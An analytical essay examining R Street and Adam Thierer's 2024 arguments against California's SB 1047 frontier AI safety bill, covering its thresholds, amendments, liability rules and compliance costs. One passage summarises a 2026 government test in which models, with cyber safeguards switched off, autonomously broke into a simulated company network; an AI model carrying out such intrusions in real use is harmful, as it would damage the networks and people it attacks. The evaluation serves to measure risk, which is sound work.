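# R Street and Adam Thierer's 2024 critiques of California's SB 1047

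## What SB 1047 proposed and what R Street published against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. He wanted the companies that train these models to guard against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and very large cyberattacks. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

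The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that gives its mission as promoting free markets and limited, effective government, opposed the bill. Adam Thierer wrote most of its analysis. In *AI at a Crossroads*, his 2025 testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, he described his job as senior fellow covering emerging technology policy. Steven Greenhut also argued against the bill in newspaper columns. He signed *Will California Outsmart AI?*, a column for The American Spectator, as R Street's Western region director.

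### What the final bill required of a developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, required a developer to first determine whether its model was a covered model. A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer made its own estimate of the cost, which had to be reasonable.

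The bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. Above that price, the operation count determines which models the bill covers, but below it a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, so the dollar threshold decides. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation count every year, but only the Legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from an inflation adjustment. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time were at roughly a tenth of the operation threshold, so the bill was mainly about future models.

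Fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model's weights with additional data. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model also became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The duties also extended to derivative models: plain copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies with smaller modifications. The June text also counted every copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. The final text added that the fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excludes cheaper fine-tunes from the definition. This was probably a drafting error, since elsewhere the final text uses $10 million as part of the test for when responsibility passes from the original developer to whoever did the fine-tuning.

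What the developer had to guard against was "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a human did them (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
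- other harms of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm done by a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity protections and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the safeguards, the tests for critical-harm risk, how those tests accounted for later modifications of the model, and the conditions for shutting it down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. It could redact the copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential material, and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted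 version. No state office had to approve the protocol before training started.

The developer also needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", again before training. This meant stopping the training run, the model, and any derivative models, but only those under the developer's own control. A copy that a stranger had downloaded and was running on other machines fell outside it. (Opponents liked to call this a kill switch, and so did the Senate's own committee staff.)

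Before using or releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. A court judging whether a developer had been careful would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

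From 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days of release. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included theft of the model's weights or a critical failure of safety controls, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

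Under SB 1047's broad whistleblower rules, a developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so, and it had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The same protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical-harm risk, as well as employees who reported an unreasonable risk from a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

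The Attorney General could enforce the bill's requirements by civil suit. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also issue injunctions and award damages, including punitive damages.

### How the text changed between February and August

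Legislators amended the bill at least nine times, going by the dates on its early drafts and in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Several of R Street's objections concerned provisions that legislators later removed, so it matters which version of the bill each document addressed.

The first column below shows the bill as of 20 March, from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The entry on the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator, is from an earlier version, since Digital Policy Alert records it in the bill as Wiener introduced it. The middle column comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which prints the 5 June text with the committee's 18 June changes marked. The last column shows the final text.

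| Provision | February–March | Early summer | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Yes, under the name "positive safety determination" | In the 5 June text; the 18 June amendments struck it out | No |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | No; a signed statement of compliance instead |
| Frontier Model Division | Yes, in the Department of Technology | Yes; the 18 June amendments moved it to the Government Operations Agency, under a new board | No; the agency issues rules, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves them |
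| Cost floor | None; 10^26 operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | $100 million, on top of the operation count | $100 million, and $10 million for fine-tuned models |
| Penalties before any harm | Possible; the summary attaches a harm condition to other remedies but none to civil penalties | Possible, on the same reading | For breaches of the safety duties, only where there is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |

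The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) introduced the name "limited duty exemption" for an exemption from most of the bill's requirements. A company that could give reasonable assurance that a planned model had no hazardous capability, and would not come close to having one, could claim the exemption by certifying this to the Division. The exemption was optional, and a company without one could still train its model if it put the full set of safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained.

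The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to make this judgment about a model that did not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the arrangement confusing, and its staff objected that if models above the compute threshold are risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them. Wiener accepted the removal of the clause at the hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. This was only partly a concession to the opponents who had attacked the clause, because every developer of a covered model now owed the full set of duties.

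The August amendments were more clearly a retreat. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that Wiener announced them on 15 August, saying they "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" without giving every party all it wanted. False statements to the state would now bring only civil penalties. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the bill's campaign site, attributed the Division's removal to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". Pluribus News described the change to penalties as clarifying that companies would face them only after a harm or a threat to public safety.

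That last description fits the large penalties on developers but is a little too broad for the whole bill. Smaller fines that did not depend on harm applied to auditors and to operators of computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction before any harm occurred, though California courts grant those only against a threat of irreparable injury.

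### What R Street published

R Street's output on the bill was a handful of short pieces and two joint letters, spread over about half a year.

- Spring 2024: an analysis by Thierer of the more than 500 AI bills then before state legislatures, which Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted in *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. Thierer singled out SB 1047 for the "sweeping powers" it would give the Frontier Model Division. The quotation places the Division in the Department of Technology, which fits a date before the June amendments. A second Reason article, *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, cites what looks like the same analysis on other California bills.
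- June 2024: the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a joint letter to Wiener and the Legislature that Thierer signed. The signers asked for substantial changes or withdrawal, on grounds of cost, liability and the effect on open-source AI. They objected to both the limited duty exemption and the $100 million floor, a pairing found in the 5 June text and gone after the committee's changes.
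- 27 August 2024: the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a joint letter that R Street signed as an institution with seven other groups. They argued that the state should penalize misuse of AI and leave model development alone. The letter went out a day before the Assembly voted.
- September 2024: a column by Greenhut, written while the bill sat on Newsom's desk, on lawmakers' lack of humility about a technology they do not understand. It ran first in The Orange County Register. R Street carried it as *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*, and Reason as *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*.
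- 30 September 2024: "California rejects AI regulatory extremism", published by the R Street Institute on its own site the day after the veto. It welcomes Newsom's decision and urges other states not to copy the bill.
- After the veto: the R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*, which recommends a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators. Under that model a state would first take stock of the laws it already has and let companies test AI products under relaxed rules.

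Of these, the June letter least accurately describes the final bill. Its signers made four objections. The first was to the limited duty exemption, which the committee removed that month. The second was partly to the fees that would fund the Frontier Model Division, which were dropped along with the Division in August. The third, about the definition of a covered model, still applied to the final text, except for the fear that the Division would inspect companies' accounts. The fourth was to criminal and civil liability, of which only civil liability remained in the final bill.

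The veto letter matches the August text more closely. Its signers acknowledged the amendments and argued against provisions it actually contained, such as the reasonable care standard and the use of average cloud prices to set the cost floor. R Street's pieces from after the veto vary in how accurately they reflect the amendments. *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* credits the amendments with eliminating the Division. The 30 September analysis still describes the bill as creating a "new general-purpose regulatory bureaucracy", which overstates the nine-member board and rule-making powers that remained.

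Greenhut's column contains a plainer mistake, which favors the bill. Greenhut credits legislators with removing provisions that exposed AI companies to criminal charges and to lawsuits by the Attorney General. Legislators did remove the perjury clause, but the Attorney General's power to sue remained in section 22606 of the text that Newsom vetoed.

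## The innovation argument: regulate uses of AI, not models

R Street's case against SB 1047 rested on a view of technology policy that Thierer had set out about a year before Wiener introduced the bill. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) argued that policymakers have to choose between two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, an innovator must show that a technology is safe before using it. Under permissionless innovation, anyone may build and sell a new technology until evidence of harm justifies a limit. Thierer compared this to choosing whether to presume a new product guilty or innocent.

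Thierer drew his evidence mostly from American history. For much of the twentieth century, federal regulators licensed broadcasters and protected telephone monopolies, and he blames the regulators for decades of delay. At a 1959 hearing of the Federal Communications Commission, people laughed when an economist proposed auctioning radio spectrum, and the agency did not start auctions until the 1990s. The internet developed under much lighter rules, and Thierer wanted AI to start the same way. A 1996 law shielded websites from liability for what their users posted, and in 1997 the Clinton administration's framework for online commerce urged governments to avoid unnecessary regulation. By 2021 the digital economy made up 10.3 percent of American GDP.

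This history is decent evidence that licensing can hold back useful and fairly harmless technology, such as cable television, but weaker evidence about a technology whose worst failures might kill large numbers of people.

SB 1047 as passed combined elements of both defaults. No state office had to approve a model, and in a lawsuit the Attorney General would have had to prove a violation, much as permissionless innovation requires. But the bill was precautionary in requiring every developer of a covered model to test it, write a protocol and be able to shut it down before anyone had evidence that the model was dangerous. The signers of the June letter instead called the limited duty exemption precautionary, which was odd because the exemption was optional.

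### Outcomes or capabilities

Thierer would rather have the law police what AI systems do once people use them. In its analysis of the veto, the R Street Institute calls this a core tenet of technology policy: regulators should address "real-world outputs and system performance" and leave the underlying capability alone. It gives three examples. The Federal Aviation Administration already oversees autonomous systems in aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration does the same in medicine, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does it for cars. Each has broad powers within a single field. R Street counts 439 federal departments with tools of this kind, plus dozens of independent agencies. (The United States has 15 cabinet departments, so the figure must include a great many smaller offices.)

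In the 2023 study, Thierer put more emphasis on remedies after something goes wrong. Agencies can recall defective products, consumer protection offices can sue over deceptive practices, and courts can award damages. Before then, he would rely on voluntary measures, such as professional standards, companies' own guidelines and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

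The examples of the FDA, the FAA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) support only part of this argument. All three agencies regulate particular uses, but the FDA and the FAA are also strongly precautionary. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies the design. NHTSA is closer to Thierer's ideal, since carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency orders recalls. SB 1047 would have required less in advance than the FDA or the FAA does. R Street concedes that these agencies may regulate too aggressively, but they are still awkward models for permissionless innovation.

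R Street's response to Colorado's AI law suggests that it cares more about when AI is regulated than about what the rules target. The law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulates uses by requiring impact assessments to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. R Street's analysis warns that such bills "raise many of the same concerns" about innovation and competition, though R Street should have found Colorado's approach much better if its objection to SB 1047 was that the bill regulated models.

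SB 1047 was also based on outcomes more than R Street implied. The computing threshold determined which developers had to look for dangers, but the bill defined those dangers as a list of outcomes, including mass casualties and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

The harder problem for a use-based approach is that a general-purpose model has many uses. The same model might draft a letter, debug a hospital's software and explain how to culture a virus. Thierer's answer works well for the hospital, which already has regulators who understand hospitals, but badly for the virus, because no regulated industry builds biological weapons. The R Street Institute's August letter argued that the law should hold bad actors directly responsible. But making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and heavier penalties are unlikely to deter someone willing to kill thousands of people. The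 developer can at least test the model and add safeguards before that person gets access to it.

Remedies after the fact, such as recalls and damages awards, have a similar limit because they can't undo the first failure. A recall of faulty brakes can still prevent further crashes, but if a model helps somebody cause mass casualties, the first failure is the one that regulators most wanted to prevent.

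Thierer's best response is that precaution also harms people. He uses the phrase "regulation by hypothesis" for rules that are based on worst cases and ignore what society loses when useful products arrive late or never. If a safer car or a better diagnosis comes five years late, people die in the meantime. He is right that these losses should count, but weighing them for SB 1047 would require an estimate of how much useful AI the bill would have delayed. Thierer's study predates the bill and could not include one, and R Street did not provide one later.

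Greenhut also doubted that legislators who knew little about a technology as complex as AI could protect anyone from its unforeseen harms. In the column that the R Street Institute republished, he quoted Assembly member Jim Wood, who admitted to knowing very little about AI before voting for the bill. The final bill partly met this objection by having developers write their own protocols, but it left the state some rule-making power, so the doubt about officials' expertise remained.

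### Were the harms theoretical?

The August letter called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical". It quoted only one of the bill's four kinds of critical harm, mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and said nobody had misused a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks) to cause such casualties. Greenhut repeated the passage in his column and compared the legislators' fears to the film "Terminator".

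The signers cited what they called the latest independent academic research, quoting it to say that large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat. Their footnote leads to ScienceDaily, a site that republishes press releases. The quoted wording is almost identical to the opening of the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), the press release that announced the research.

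Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt led the study, and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath was a co-author. They investigated "emergent abilities", which are abilities a language model has although nobody trained it for them, such as answering questions about social situations. Some researchers had feared that larger models would keep acquiring such abilities, including dangerous ones such as planning, and that nobody could predict which would come next.

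The team gave models unfamiliar tasks in thousands of experiments and found a simpler explanation in a combination of memory, skill with language and "in-context learning", a model's known ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They concluded that the models had no emergent ability to reason and needed explicit instructions to do complex tasks.

This finding does not support the argument that the letter's signers used it to make. The experiments concerned what models do without instructions. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon is instructing it, so a finding that models depend on instructions gives little reassurance about misuse. The researchers said that people could still misuse the technology, and Gurevych warned that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". "Existential" is also the wrong standard, because SB 1047 would have counted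 a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage as a critical harm even if it did not threaten humanity's survival.

The study is more relevant to another of the bill's categories, serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. The signers could also fairly have cited Tayyar Madabushi's statement in the release that regulating on the basis of perceived existential threats would be premature. Tayyar Madabushi (2025) repeated the point in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* and urged governments to concentrate on existing problems such as fake news. His view is close to R Street's position, but it is about priorities and goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

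Later evidence counts against the letter. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, found growing evidence that frontier models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, some of it from the few months since the March draft.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a British government study, now provides a much more direct demonstration for cyberattacks. The researchers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, put its design through a security review, and planted no way in. A model had to find and exploit a route by itself. The institute reported in a blog post that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Only eight months earlier, the institute had reported the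 first model to get through a much easier test, on a small and weakly defended network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Someone using the released version would face obstacles that the test left out.

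The result shows a capability in a simulation, and no real company suffered harm. It does not contradict the letter's literal statement about past mass-casualty events, but it makes "entirely theoretical" a poor description of the cyber risk. It is also hard to reconcile with the Bath researchers' expectation that models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills.

The remaining disagreement is about which evidence should trigger regulation. R Street says in its analysis that government should act on "provable risks" in specific applications. If proof requires actual victims, one can accept that standard and still oppose a bill like SB 1047. That position is much harder to defend if a controlled test counts as proof of risk, because controlled tests before release were a large part of what the bill required.

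### Where the threshold fell

R Street also called the bill's threshold arbitrary. The most specific version of this complaint, in the June letter, is that because computing gets cheaper, one company could train a model above the cost threshold and be covered by the rules, while a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape them.

The arithmetic bears this out, within limits. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, which is roughly 40 percent of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2024. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

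10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows what runs of different sizes would cost at two illustrative rental prices.

| Operations | At $2.00 per chip-hour | At $1.40 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | $10 million |
| 10^26 | $139 million | $97 million |
| 10^27 | $1.39 billion | $972 million |

A run slightly above 10^26 operations therefore costs more than the $100 million threshold at $2 and less at $1.40, with the crossover at $1.44, even though the model and any danger it poses are the same. This happens only near the threshold, and a run ten times larger stays far above it at both prices.

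Six months is also a rather short time for prices to fall. If rental prices fell steadily by 30 percent a year, they would fall by about 16 percent in six months. The competitor's cost would then be below the bill's $100 million threshold only if the first company's run had cost less than about $120 million.

This criticism of the bill's logic is sound. If 10^26 operations make a model worth testing, the cost of training it shouldn't matter. But it is less clear that the criticism supports R Street's conclusion. The bill originally had no cost threshold, and it covered models that performed about as well on benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations, so the cheaper competitor could not have escaped regulation by waiting for prices to drop. Adding the $100 million threshold spared smaller companies but created the inconsistency. Regulating more models would remove that inconsistency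 as easily as regulating none.

The R Street Institute's August letter made a different complaint about the same definition, saying that the bill let the Government Operations Agency revise the meaning of "covered model" and so would leave developers subject to "regulatory whim". This is half right, because from 2027 the agency could have changed the operation count but not the $100 million threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had cut the count to 10^25, it would have added only models between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, since smaller models would still have been exempt on cost. At $1.40 per chip-hour, the cut would have added no models.

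The signers had a stronger argument about cloud prices. They pointed out that large customers negotiate their own discounts and terms, so an "average market price" is hard to establish. In the example above, the difference between two plausible prices decides whether the law applies. The bill let developers make a reasonable estimate, which would have helped, but a company near the threshold would still have had to guess whether the Attorney General would accept its estimate.

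By 2026 the threshold had a larger problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), notes that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most."

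When California's legislators debated SB 1047, the most advanced models were still below its compute threshold, and later ones were expected to cross it. Many of Anthropic's later models were far more capable but stayed below the threshold, because the company's researchers got more out of each operation. The bill's original text would also have missed these models, unless regulators had caught them through its benchmark test.

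Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations, used alone, can miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

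This shows R Street was right that the threshold was a poor measure of danger. But the threshold would have missed powerful models, which is the opposite of the error R Street worried about. Lowering the operation count would not have been enough to fix this. A run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the price would have to rise above $14 per chip-hour before such a run passed the bill's cost threshold. The obvious fix is to test models directly for dangerous capabilities and rely less on training cost, but that would move policy further from Thierer's preference for leaving capabilities unregulated.

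### Compliance costs and the predicted exodus

The June letter predicted that compliance would be expensive enough to drive businesses out of California and discourage new ones. It also said that losing even a few AI startups could hurt the state's budget, which depends heavily on capital gains taxes. Greenhut thought the rules would be hardest on young companies without the lawyers to handle them.

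The bill's cost thresholds, $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, would have exempted most startups. A firm that built an app on an existing model, or trained a small one, would have owed none of a developer's duties. Some companies that spend $100 million on a training run call themselves startups, but they can afford legal advice. Smaller firms could still have been affected indirectly if the bill had made large developers less willing to release models for others to build on.

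R Street offered no estimate of what complying with SB 1047 would cost. The only compliance figures in Thierer's 2023 study are the European Commission's estimates for the EU's AI Act. The Commission estimated that the quality management system required by the act would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up, plus $71,400 a year to maintain. At the top of that range, the first year would cost about $400,000, or 0.4 percent of a $100 million training run, the smallest that SB 1047 covered. The bill's requirements differed from the act's, and its annual audits and testing might well have cost more, but even ten times the European figure would be 4 percent of the cost of such a run.

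Delay could be much more expensive than paperwork. Thierer feared that mandatory AI audits would go the way of assessments under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Those assessments started out a few pages long and now run more than 600 pages and take 4.5 years on average. His fear is reasonable for mandatory reviews in general, but much of the waiting comes from needing an official to finish a review before proceeding, and SB 1047 did not require that. The delay would have come from a developer's own testing, or from finding a risk that it could not reduce.

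Thierer and the signers of the August letter both cited Europe as evidence that regulation drives technology companies away. Thierer wrote that it was difficult to name a leading global information technology company based there, though a few pages later he listed SAP, a German company, among the large technology companies with ethical guidelines for AI. Europe does have far fewer leading technology companies than the United States, but it also has less venture capital and a market divided by language. Thierer did not try to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of regulation.

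R Street also weakened the prediction that developers would leave California when it complained, in its analysis of the veto, that SB 1047's mandates were not limited to California companies. If so, a developer could not have escaped the mandates by moving its offices to Texas. It would have had to stop offering its models in California, which is a much bigger sacrifice. New founders might still have seen the bill as a sign of hostility and settled elsewhere, but because of the veto, nobody could find out how many would have.

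## Liability for misuse and the effect on open-source models

Even a developer that could easily afford SB 1047's audits and testing might have worried that California would hold it responsible for a crime someone else committed with its model. R Street and its allies thought this would be unfair. They argued that a frontier model is a general-purpose tool and its developer cannot control what every user does with it, so the law should punish whoever misuses it. The R Street Institute's August letter quoted eight members of Congress from California, who said it was unreasonable to expect developers to completely control their users' actions. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, added in a letter to Wiener that federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

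Developers do lack that control, but the conclusion follows only if people are never responsible for what others do with their property, and California law sometimes holds them responsible. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the state's Supreme Court held that the owners of a bulldozer could be liable for leaving it unlocked overnight, after some drunk young men started it and could not stop it. The owners could have locked the bulldozer even though they could not control the young men. SB 1047 applied similar reasoning to AI by requiring reasonable care from developers rather than complete control.

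### Criminal liability and the perjury clause

The R Street Institute's June letter warned of "criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control". It was wrong about criminal liability, which in the California Legislature's 5 June text came from perjury. A developer claiming the limited duty exemption had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and one without an exemption had to certify its compliance every year. These certifications covered the developer's own tests and safeguards, so a terrorist's later misuse of the model could not make an honest certification a crime.

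Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, pointed out in May 2024 that California's perjury law applies only to people who know their statement is false, and that the state saw only a handful of prosecutions in 2022. Under the 5 June text, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements. The text required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty, although the June letter's signers said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models.

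Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument against the perjury clause. The firm conceded that perjury requires willfulness and knowledge, but pointed out that the sworn statements would be vague. Executives would have to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. An executive who left out a remote danger might fear prosecution after a disaster, and lawyers would advise listing every conceivable risk. This would make the certifications less informative even if prosecutors never brought a case. Legislators removed the clause in August.

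The warning about civil liability was more accurate. The 5 June text required developers to provide reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using a model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. A developer would have been liable for its own failure to provide those safeguards, but a lawsuit might well have arisen from a crime committed by someone else.

### The Attorney General's power to sue

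In the September column that the R Street Institute republished, Greenhut mistakenly said that legislators had removed AI companies' exposure to lawsuits by the Attorney General. His mistake may have come from a narrower change. *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a new condition that limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat but left the Attorney General free to sue.

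The final text was harsher in one respect, because it let courts grant injunctions without harm or an imminent threat, which the 5 June text had required. But it added that requirement for the large penalties, whereas the 5 June text had set no such condition for its civil penalty.

Greenhut also warned in the same sentence that companies would face "incalculable penalties". This is hard to reconcile with his claim about lawsuits, because the bill let only the Attorney General seek those penalties. They were also easy to calculate, as a percentage of the cost of training. Damages were less predictable, since the bill didn't cap them.

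### A $600 million attack on a power grid

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model and lets anyone download it. A criminal then spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy for cyberattacks and uses it to cause $600 million in damage to California's power grid.

The criminal could go to prison and would owe damages to the victims, but is unlikely to have $600 million. SB 1047 would not have increased the criminal's liability. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters wrote about the August text, anyone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing power is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill. The table therefore compares what the company might owe under the two versions of the bill and under ordinary negligence law.

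| | 5 June text | Final text | Ordinary negligence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue the company | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The utility and other victims |
| Status of the criminal's copy | A derivative, since the fine-tuning used under 25 percent of the original computing power | Unclear; read literally, not a derivative | Irrelevant; the court asks whether the misuse was foreseeable |
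| What the plaintiff must prove | A violation, such as inadequate safeguards or an unreasonable claim to an exemption | A violation, such as a lack of reasonable care; for a penalty, also that it caused harm or an imminent threat | A duty to the victim, a lack of reasonable care, causation and loss |
| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million for a first violation, $60 million for a later one | The same | None |
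| Damages | Yes, including punitive damages | Yes, including punitive damages | Yes, potentially the victims' full recoverable losses, plus punitive damages in extreme cases |

A drafting error in the California Legislature's final text would have given the company a defense. The text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the company's lawyers could argue that the $2 million copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative, and that the company had no duties concerning it. The Attorney General could reply that the company had released the original model, and that the bill prohibited releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would materially enable a critical harm. The company's safety protocol also had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning at any cost. The Attorney General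 would probably have won, but under the June text the company would not have had this defense at all.

The Attorney General would then have to show that the company had been careless, for example by not testing whether fine-tuning could make the model good at cyberattacks, or by releasing the model after learning that it could. The company would have a strong defense, even though the attack succeeded, if it had tested thoroughly, followed its protocol and taken as much care as similar developers.

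The harm must also result from the violation. According to the supporters' summary, judges would often ask whether the criminal could have done the same thing without the developer's model. If a different, freely available model would have worked just as well, the case against the developer would be much weaker. For cyberattacks, the final text also narrowed the definition of critical harm to attacks that the model itself carries out or gives precise instructions for, so helping the criminal tidy up code would not be enough.

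The $20 million maximum penalty is about 3 percent of the damage, so the company would have more to fear from a damages award. It is unclear how large that award could have been, because legislators dropped the June text's reference to damages "to persons aggrieved", leaving it uncertain whose losses the Attorney General could recover. Punitive damages would require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which are much worse than carelessness.

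Even without SB 1047, the utility could sue the company for negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The utility would have to convince a court that this duty covered the company's release of the model, and that the criminal's attack was foreseeable enough for the company to share liability. In 2024, it was uncertain how courts would apply these rules to AI models.

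Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was much more limited than Wiener thought, because contracts between software companies and their users often prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. That limit would not protect the company from a utility that had no contract with it and whose equipment was physically damaged. The company would have a better defense against shops that only lost sales in the blackout. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income lost because of a gas leak that had not damaged their property.

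The supporters' summary presented the bill as clarifying duties that developers already had under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. That was mostly right about reasonable care, but it understated how much the bill would have added through mandatory audits, large penalties and the Attorney General's power to sue. The bill also preserved all existing claims, so both the Attorney General and the utility could have sued the company.

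### Tort law as the alternative

In an essay that the R Street Institute published after the veto, Thierer endorsed targeted regulation combined with tort liability as an alternative to SB 1047, calling it "the superior way to address AI concerns" despite its many faults. A month earlier, R Street had signed a letter objecting that SB 1047 would require developers to take reasonable care. These positions seem contradictory, since most tort cases about accidents depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care.

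R Street could consistently accept ordinary negligence liability and oppose SB 1047 if it objected to how the bill enforced the duty of reasonable care. A negligence suit requires an injured party, and courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case. SB 1047 would have imposed paperwork and audits on every covered developer, including those that never harmed anyone. R Street could also believe that developers should be liable when their own products malfunction but not when a criminal deliberately misuses them.

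However, the letter's signers objected to the reasonable care requirement itself, on the grounds that developers cannot control their users. If that is a good reason to reject the duty in a statute, it is also a good reason for a court to reject it in the utility's negligence case. Thierer reassured readers that "trial lawyers are always ready to pounce", but lawsuits would not deter careless developers if courts refused to hold them responsible for misuse. R Street could resolve this tension by saying when a developer should be liable for a crime that its model made possible.

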